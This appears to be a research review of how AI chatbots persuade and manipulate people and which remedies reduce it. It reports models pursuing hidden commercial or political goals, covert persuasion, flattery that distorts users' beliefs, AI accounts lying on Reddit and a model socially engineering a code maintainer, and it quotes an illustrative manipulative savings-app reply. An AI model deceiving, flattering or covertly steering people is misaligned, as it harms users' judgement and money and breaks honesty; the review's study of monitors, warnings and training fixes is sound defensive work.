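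The most informative comparison is between Gemini's two versions, because both were interactive and both argued for one side. A better test would add a third version that had the same goal and made about as many claims, but gave only accurate and relevant reasons. Comparing that version with the model told to manipulate would give a much closer estimate of the effect of manipulation. Varying one cue at a time would then show which tactics mattered.

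Participants also had little to lose. Researchers cannot ethically trick people out of their savings, so they used small bonuses and invented products. In Google's announcement, King warns that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Manipulation might work less well when someone's own money is at stake, or better when a person is lonely or frightened and has been talking to the same chatbot for months. Google is exploring how to test deeply held beliefs ethically, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents.

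### What developers can test and change

A hidden goal produced most of the effect even when the model was not instructed to manipulate, so training a model only to avoid using guilt and fear would probably leave much of its influence intact. It makes sense to address the goal as well. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their chatbots, so that auditors would not have to infer them from conversations.

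Some models pursue such goals less often than others. In the same study, three Gemini models pushed the business's preferred option in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when simply told to promote it, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1%, even when the instructions offered points for success. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the option in 31.3% of replies but was less likely to exploit a customer's situation when the customer was short of money than when money was no problem. The study did not measure whether customers would have followed the advice.

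Measuring that requires human participants, and Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing models in the fields and countries where people will use them. Their own study needed more than 10,000 participants for one model. Shen and colleagues instead asked language models to read a conversation and predict the person's final belief. The predicted changes correlated moderately with the real ones (0.38 to 0.46), far better than the scores for manipulative tactics did. But the typical error was 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale, about as large as the usual variation in the changes themselves. Such predictions therefore could not replace tests on people, though they might help researchers decide which models to test first.

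## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use

In the experiments on politics, conspiracy theories and manipulation, people were paid to discuss a set topic with a chatbot. In everyday use, a chatbot designed to shift political views has to wait for the topic to come up, or raise it and risk being noticed. In May 2025, xAI's Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which made the tampering obvious. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler approach.

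### A chatbot with a private goal

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get to know it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- Hidden persuasion (1,422 people): the chatbot had a private instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
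- Ordinary chatbot (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Open persuasion (632 people): participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation during the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Under its private instruction, the chatbot had to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, money or taxes, and then add one or two sentences making its case. It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

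Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Politicians say little about it, so many Americans have no settled view, and it connects naturally with everyday questions about work and money. AI companies may also want to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

### One point against twenty-one

At the end, participants answered three questions about basic income. The researchers also treated one of these, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot, counting support as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against. The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for, and how people rated the chatbot, compared with those who had no such persuasion. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

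| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in imaginary votes (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Seemed to be trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Felt biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

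The effect of the hidden persuasion is barely distinguishable from zero. It was significant in the researchers' preregistered test, which looked for movement in only one direction. But none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment found a significant effect, and the estimate for the imaginary ballot is consistent with no effect. The open conversation was about ten times as effective.

### Exposure and effect per exposure

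Hidden persuasion failed because the chatbot rarely got to make its case and had little effect when it did.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations in the hidden-persuasion group. After five weeks, two-thirds of that group had not encountered the subject. The researchers then gave all participants a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, which created more openings. Even so, the chatbot never raised basic income with 40% of the group. Other political subjects would have offered even fewer openings. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

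Some of the mentions were too hedged to count as arguing the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue that side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction could change minds only through those conversations, the effect on the people it reached is the overall effect divided by that share:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

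This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Half the people never heard the argument, which accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five is because those who did hear it changed their minds less.

Forgetting probably explains part of the fivefold difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the hidden-persuasion group had heard the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people selected themselves by what they talked about, so the figure is only suggestive. The researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the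 21-point shift would have lasted. In the British debate experiment, most of the AI's effect had disappeared after ten months.

The hidden messages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. This fits the British finding that persuasion rises with the amount of information, though the experiment did not vary length separately.

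Velez and colleagues also report that people who were exposed to the argument more often were not persuaded more. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to make its argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as the third with the fewest, but did not change their minds more. However, the average effect was so small that this test could easily have missed a real difference.

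### What users noticed

People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.11 standard deviations. They trusted it as much as the other group trusted theirs and sent about as many messages.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that argued more often or more forcefully would persuade more people but also drive more users away. The figures are consistent with this, since hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the open conversation's effect both on opinions and on how biased the chatbot seemed. However, participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary customers.

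### Concealment or lack of opportunity

In this experiment, people changed their minds far more when a chatbot argued with them at length and they could tell it was trying to persuade them. That counts against the idea that AI persuades mainly by escaping notice, though many people fear it will change people's politics without their knowledge.

The main experiment's small hidden effect does not show that concealment makes persuasion weaker, and an earlier trial on the same platform suggests that it doesn't. For nine days in July, the researchers gave 4,423 people a chatbot with one of two secret instructions and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media benefits mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the main experiment's hidden effect. The effect was still 0.10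 after three weeks, but by nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. A chatbot with a hidden aim can evidently persuade quite well once people are discussing the subject, but the chatbot's difficulty with basic income was getting people to discuss it.

The one-sided version also made people less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this effect was still detectable eight weeks after the trial. The private instruction was to search for favourable evidence and not to volunteer any harms, so the chatbot could have produced this effect by cherry-picking, without making any false claims.

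The main experiment also does not compare persuasion that engages reasoning with persuasion that bypasses it. Both chatbots gave arguments, and the researchers did not vary how good these were. The chatbot's aim was hidden. On Susser and colleagues' view of manipulation as hidden influence, this was manipulation even when the argument was sound. If they are right, this was a process harm that had very little effect on what people believed.

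### How far the result extends

The experiment covered one policy and an unusual group of voters. The researchers emailed almost five million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. About half of the participants were Democrats, compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states. Participants also voted more regularly than average.

Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on subjects where people have firm opinions. Paying people to chat and suggesting economic questions probably also gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade than it would normally have. But a determined company could go further than the researchers did by training the model to persuade, steering its choice of sources across many subjects, or influencing people who had used it for years instead of weeks.

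The private instruction also left out flattery and emotional dependence, two of the most plausible ways for a chatbot to gain influence over someone. The chatbot did not praise people for agreeing with it or try to become their confidant, and the researchers measured its effect only on a political opinion. The weak result for brief remarks about basic income is therefore little evidence of how much a chatbot could influence someone who consults it every night about their marriage.

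### The case that laboratory results overstate the danger

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people, however cheap the conversation becomes.

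In the American midterm elections of November 2026, some candidates used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 people contacted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Even if each of the 170 conversations had as large an effect as the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain about 36 votes (170 × 0.21). The real number would probably be much lower, because voters' opinions of candidates are harder to shift than their opinions of an unfamiliar policy.

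Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had won over many voters, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many things cause polling errors and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point benefit from the advertisements. Advertisements made with AI are also very different from the conversations with AI that the laboratory studies tested.

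Foreign influence campaigns have not done well either. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained traction with real audiences, and many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

People can also find an AI convincing without acting on what it says. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbot as more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donated no differently. This chatbot was meant to give advice, whereas the one that raised money for Save the Children in the British experiment was meant to get donations.

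### What the meta-analysis can settle

Writers on both sides of this dispute cite *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found no reliable difference in persuasiveness. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

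This average measures AI's lead over people, so it would be zero if both persuaded equally strongly or if neither persuaded at all. It therefore doesn't show that AI persuasion is weak outside the laboratory. All seven studies recruited participants through online panels, and seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages instead of conversations. The search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. The debate experiment, which used much newer models in live conversation, found a clear advantage for AI over skilled humans.

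The results varied a great deal between studies. Tadepalli attributes most of the variation to the language model, the topic and whether people had a conversation, but the evidence for that is thin. None of these factors had a significant effect when Hölbling and colleagues tested it alone. Together they explained 82% of the variation, but a statistical model with that many factors can fit almost any set of 12 results. The combined analysis also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

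### Replies to the sceptics

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI has had less influence in the world than experiments suggest, but thinks that experiments can also understate what models can do. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users. They also lied freely, for example posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Ethical researchers cannot normally test such tactics, which remain available to people with bad intentions. The accounts also did not face the obstacle that the sceptics emphasise, because the forum's members had come looking for arguments.

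Opportunities for political persuasion also increase near elections, when they matter most. Elections and voting were the subject of 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026) and more than 5% on Election Day (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Most people wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to ask for help deciding. Voters often know little about these contests, so a biased answer could matter more there than in a race for governor. Campaigns could also be a source of bias. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points.

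Outside politics, people often ask for advice because they intend to act on it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but did little to change their understanding of economics. Participants may have sensibly deferred to good advice, but they might have followed bad advice just as readily.

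Some harms require persuading only one person. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions state-linked groups that use AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. It also describes a test in which a model used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Election results would never reveal this kind of influence. These cases don't contradict Tadepalli's argument, which is limited to politics and social media, but they show how much it leaves out.

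A further reply is that AI's social influence is within the human range today but could soon exceed it, as Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*. Better arguments alone would not overcome the shortage of attention that limited the hidden chatbot. But a more capable model might get better at finding openings to persuade, or at making people want to talk to it.

### Influence that users ask for

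The strongest evidence that ordinary chatbot use can distort people's judgement comes from personal conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could cause what they call disempowerment, where someone comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

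About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming their belief in a government plot against them. About 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

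The most common cause was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. Users usually asked for confirmation and built on it, and their beliefs often became more elaborate during the conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

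These figures are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but there were only four levels, so it could often have confused mild cases with moderate ones. There was no control group, and some users would have held the same beliefs without Claude. The figures may also miss people who regretted following a chatbot's advice but never returned to say so.

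The obstacles that limited the hidden political chatbot are largely absent here. That chatbot had to slip a couple of sentences into a conversation about something else, while these users raised the subject themselves and sometimes pursued it for dozens of messages. The commercial incentive also differs, because hidden persuasion made people less willing to keep using the chatbot, whereas users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

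Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch a secretly political chatbot by repeatedly sending it the same questions and watching for changes in its answers. That should work when a hidden instruction affects millions of users in the same way. It would be much less likely to catch a chatbot that agrees with one frightened person's suspicions after fifty messages, because an auditor's standalone questions would not reproduce the conversation that led to the agreement.

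## Mitigations that act on the mechanism

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues mapped mechanisms of persuasion and proposed ways for developers to weaken them. Developers could instruct a model to write non-manipulative text, build classifiers that recognise manipulative language, or penalise such language during training. They could also use interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. El-Sayed and colleagues said more research was needed on how well these methods work.

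Researchers have since tried each of these ideas and also tested ways to help users resist persuasion. Most tests of changes to a model examine only what it writes. Tests of warnings and advisers usually measure what people believe or decide, so they provide better evidence that a remedy reduces influence.

### Instructions to the model

The easiest remedy is to change the system prompt, which was OpenAI's first response to GPT-4o's flattery. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another language model played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages, for example by insisting or citing personal experience. A third model judged whether the chatbot gave in or flattered the user, and separately whether it acknowledged what the user was going through.

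The researchers wanted both scores because a model can avoid sycophancy by being cold. They imagine someone who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. In a good reply, the model says that the earth is round and also responds to the person's humiliation.

With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke it. Telling them to put accuracy first lowered the rate for all eight, but all eight also became more likely to ignore or misrepresent what the user had shared. The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for warmth as well as accuracy and tried it on four of the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the most:

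| Prompt for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The combined prompt prevented most of the loss of warmth but also reduced the benefit. It might do worse elsewhere because the researchers tuned it to their own scoring rules. Still, warmth seems worth keeping, since Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not make sycophantic replies more influential.

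### Training against sycophancy

Whoever deploys a model can leave a prompt out, so many researchers prefer to change the model itself. Some change the preference data, meaning the pairs of better and worse answers that a model learns from. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, argue that models side with users partly because training considers nobody else. In one of their examples, a busy academic asks whether to let AI write their reviews of other people's conference papers. Their method has four steps:

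1. The model lists other people whom the decision affects and keeps the most relevant, here the papers' authors, the organiser who relies on the reviews and the academic's partner.
2. It writes a range of answers, some of them from those people's points of view, because otherwise nearly all would support the user.
3. A frozen copy of the model plays each person, including the user, and accepts or vetoes each answer.
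4. Answers that everyone accepts count as better than answers that anyone vetoes, and the model trains on these pairs.

The researchers tried this on four small models. Endorsement of plans to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On Reddit disputes where the community had blamed the poster, the share of replies clearing the poster fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. The researchers also tested pairs of posts giving each side's version of the same quarrel. The models told both narrators they were in the right in 62.9% of pairs before training and 26.6% afterwards.

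As a side effect of the training, some models began to answer as one of the people in the story and describe their own hurt feelings. A further round of training fixed this. A more basic limit is that the model imagines the partner or organiser from the user's account alone, so the method makes it consider other people's interests but can't supply their side of the facts.

Anthropic has used a related approach on its commercial models. Its report *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. The company therefore invented relationship problems in which the user criticises Claude's first assessment or gives it a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy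 of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

Anthropic tested the result by giving new models the openings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much of this drop came from the new training, because many things change between models. It also did not measure what users went on to believe or do.

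Another option is to keep the data and correct the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with the user:

corrected reward = reward − penalty × agreement

Suppose raters' preferences put a flattering answer 0.5 points ahead of a frank one. Subtracting 0.8 points for agreement puts the frank answer 0.3 points ahead, so training favours it. The paper proves that, of all the ways to stop training from making the model more sycophantic, a correction of this form changes the trained model least. But the correction needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and a crude one would also penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right.

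A third group of methods works on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers compare these numbers in sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, find the direction in which they differ, and shift them toward the non-sycophantic side while the model writes. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), this reduced sycophancy in all 30 set-ups, for example from 46.9% to 32.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, but even the best results left sycophancy at about 25%.

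*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that steering models along directions for critical characters reduced sycophancy about as well as using a direction made specifically for sycophancy, although steering too strongly degraded one model's output. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used very little data to retrain only the units most closely linked to sycophancy in two small Gemma models.

El-Sayed and colleagues liked interpretability because it does not rely on a rater noticing manipulation in a finished text. That advantage is limited, since someone still has to label examples of sycophancy before researchers can find the corresponding direction in the model's activations.

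Researchers can also use these directions to look for the source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored training data by how strongly each example pointed in the sycophantic direction. Preference data did not consistently score higher than the model answers that developers train on beforehand, so cleaning up the preference data alone may not be enough. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two further studies in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic, and conclude that no training fix is yet established.

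All these results concern what models write, and less flattering text may be just as influential. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, but validation alone did not. A model that praised users less but still gave them only the facts on their side might score much better and shift their views just as much.

### Refusing to persuade

For some aims, such as recruiting terrorists, no form of persuasion is acceptable, and the obvious remedy is for the model to refuse. The research organisation FAR.AI found that models almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many would try to persuade another person to commit one.

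In FAR.AI's test, researchers instruct a model to convince someone of a statement, give it a first message in which that person disagrees, and count how often the model tries to persuade them. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to calls for violence. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models from late 2025. On clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried in 35% of cases.

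Gemini's result depended on the set-up. When the researchers stopped describing the task as research and removed a plea to persuade "as if your life depends on it", the rate fell to 75%. The rate was about 90% when the model reasoned briefly and about 25% when it reasoned at length, while the GPT and Claude models stayed near zero in both cases. Earlier Gemini releases had also varied widely. Near-complete refusal is clearly possible, but developers have to test for it with every release.

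The test measures only whether models attempt to persuade, because testing whether such arguments work on people would be unethical. Refusal also depends on the topic rather than the method of persuasion. The same GPT and Claude models refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. A rule about topics also would not stop a chatbot from using guilt to sell a savings account.

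### Recognising persuasive text

A classifier could in principle detect an appeal to guilt on any topic. Developers could use it to block a reply, warn the user or penalise the model in training. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) showed, using about 65,000 AI-written texts in six languages, that how well detection works depends on how openly the text persuades.

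The researchers began with persuasive passages written by people, taken from news articles, diplomats' posts and a Reddit debating forum. Language models then paraphrased each passage, made its persuasion subtler or stronger, or wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. Four models with no special training for the task then had to distinguish these texts from unpersuasive ones. The table shows how two of these four models scored on English news.

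| Persuasive text | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| AI rewrite, subtler | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| AI rewrite, stronger | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AI text from a summary | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The score, F1, combines the share of flagged texts that were persuasive with the share of persuasive texts that the classifier flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1. Since half the texts were persuasive, a program that flagged everything would score 0.67, so even the results on human writing are modest. On the Reddit arguments, none of the four models beat 0.67 by a useful margin.

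Across the English texts, subtle rewriting lowered scores by 20% on average. Openly persuasive text is easier to spot when AI writes it than when people do, probably because AI overuses obvious signals such as commands and superlatives. In the subtle versions, the models used "might" more often and tended to use plain statements instead of exclamations and rhetorical questions. For example, "Only a fool keeps cash!" might become "Some savers might find that cash disappoints them", which points the reader to the same conclusion.

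The researchers did not test whether the subtle versions still persuaded people. Their classifiers were also designed to detect persuasion of any kind, and a filter that blocked all persuasion would block good arguments too. Manipulation is harder to identify than persuasion in general. When Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to score manipulative cues, it had difficulty scoring borderline replies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that two people who labeled the tactics in 100 replies agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect), and that a language model's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11).

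### Showing users the tactics

DISARM tested whether exposing manipulation protects people. To avoid the problem of detecting manipulation, the study required its chatbot to write a private plan before each reply, naming any tactic it would use and the hidden aim the tactic would serve. The interface then read the plan. The study therefore shows what disclosure could achieve with a nearly perfect detector, which nobody has for a chatbot that doesn't reveal its plans.

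After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag appears under every reply that contains a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag highlights the phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may be affecting the reader and what aim it may serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label shows the share of replies with tactics and ends with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done.

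The layers came from interviews with 12 people who tried a prototype. They liked the tags but largely ignored a detailed panel beside the chat, which some found overwhelming.

In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful aim, such as nudging people who asked about money towards risky decisions. The disclosures cut the average shift towards that aim by 78%. People who saw them also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 against 4.3 out of 7) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 against 5.0). They were just as confident in their final opinions as people who didn't see the disclosures.

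Participants went along with the chatbot in 40.5% of their messages, disputed what it had told them in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Those who went along more often also moved further towards its hidden aim, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade pushed back more from the start.

Participants received the notice, the tags and the summary together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The notice may have accounted for much of the benefit, because a general warning can be effective without tags.

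### A second model as adviser

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a remedy that could work with any chatbot. A second language model, the warden, reads the conversation. After each turn, it either stays silent or privately warns the user that the chatbot may be steering them and suggests how to respond. The warden can't see the chatbot's private reasoning or block its messages.

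The 120 participants each made four decisions: which of two candidates to hire, how much file access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to pitch to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. In those decisions, participants made the choice the chatbot was pushing 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The reduction was smallest for hiring, where it could have been due to chance.

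The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the model it monitored, Gemini 3 Flash. In simulations with language models in place of people, even much weaker wardens helped. This matters because the most persuasive models may be more capable than any model available to monitor them.

The tasks suited a warden, however, because participants had already read the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds and fees. When reminded that someone was steering them, they could return to that good information. A person who hears an invented statistic from a chatbot at home has no comparable information to return to.

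### Warnings, preparation and labels

Simple warnings can work without a detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model that usually argued against their view. Before the discussion, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side.

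The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). This was a reduction of about 2 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 3 in the second, because the conversations had not changed people's attitudes much. Telling people which side the model would argue for did not help significantly more. Whether the model used facts or emotional appeals also did not seem to matter, which suggests that the warning led people to discount the chatbot as a whole rather than spot particular tricks.

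That is a better result than Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues got with their banners about sycophancy, which did not measurably change how right people felt they were in a quarrel. The direction of the argument may explain the difference. People can use a warning about an opposing argument as a reason to keep their view, but when a chatbot agrees with them, heeding the warning means doubting themselves, which is less welcome.

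People can also prepare to resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through training and then met a persuasive AI. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than other people's (odds ratio 0.58). If half of an unprepared group were persuaded, about 37% of a prepared group would be. The result was only just statistically significant.

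Another idea is to prompt people to think before they accept an answer. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment suggests that this would have a limited effect. Even with bonuses and immediate feedback, which are stronger encouragement than an on-screen prompt, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A prompt is also little use to someone who lacks the facts needed to judge the answer.

Labeling text as AI-written is a popular proposal among policymakers, but it seems to be the least effective mitigation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed people messages about public policies and told some that an AI wrote them, some that a human did, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on people's opinions, on how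 accurate they thought the message was, or on whether they would share it, even though 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it.

Earlier evidence was mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several experiments in which people thought less of a message or its source when they knew that AI had written it. In one, they rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice, so people can apparently think less of a source without ignoring its argument. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, a label also doesn't mention that the author may be trying to persuade the reader and may be leaving things out.

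### The remedies applied to one reply

Suppose a savings app has instructed its chatbot to promote a growth fund. A user writes that they are thinking of moving their emergency savings into it, but their partner thinks this is reckless. The chatbot replies:

> You've clearly thought about this more carefully than your partner has. The fund has grown by 11% a year since 2023, and nobody has ever lost money in it over twelve months. If you leave your savings in cash, you'll be letting your family down.

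The growth figure is true, but the fund fell by 30% in 2022. The reply leaves that out, and it makes the claim that nobody has ever lost money false. Nobody has tested the remedies on this reply, but their designs suggest what each would do:

| Remedy | Praise | Guilt | False claim | Missing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | Probably removes it | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
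| Instruction to be truthful | Little effect | Little effect | Probably removes it | May not restore it |
| Refusal by topic | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Tags for visible tactics | Flags it | Flags it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Second model | May flag it | May flag it | Needs the fund's record | Needs the fund's record |
| General warning | May weaken it | May weaken it | May weaken it | May weaken it |
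| "Written by AI" label | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Remedies aimed at visible tactics address the praise and the guilt, which are probably the less persuasive half of the reply. In the British experiments, models were most persuasive when they gave facts, and Costello and colleagues found that invented facts can persuade about as well as real ones. A reply that passed every check for tone could still include the claim that "the fund has grown by 11% a year since 2023, and nobody has ever lost money in it over twelve months."

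A truthful model, or a second model with access to the figures, could remove the false sentence by checking it against the fund's record. The missing loss is harder to catch because everything else the reply states about the fund is true, so a checker has to know what a fair answer would have included. Costello and colleagues tested an instruction to be truthful, and it did not prevent this kind of misleading argument. A more promising design would ask the second model for the most important fact against the recommendation, whether or not the reply looks manipulative. In this case, the user would learn about the 30% fall.

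A DISARM-style interface could also help by revealing that the chatbot is set up to promote the fund. The user might then look up the fund's history. The interface can only reveal this if it has access to the chatbot's instructions, which the company running the app may not want to share.

### The cost to good advice

A warning that makes people discount everything a chatbot writes will sometimes lead them to reject sound advice. Of the studies that warned people about manipulation, only the one by Wachowiak and colleagues tested this directly, by giving participants honest chatbots for half of their decisions. In these conversations, participants made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often when the warden was present. The warden wrongly classified a fair discussion of the candidates as steering in the hiring task, and honest advice to seek the best expected return as possible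 manipulation in the investment task.

A loss of 8.6 points looks small beside a gain of 35.0, but honest conversations may be far more common than manipulative ones. If *p* is the share of conversations in which the chatbot has a hidden goal, the warden prevents as many bad decisions as it causes when:

35.0 × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.20

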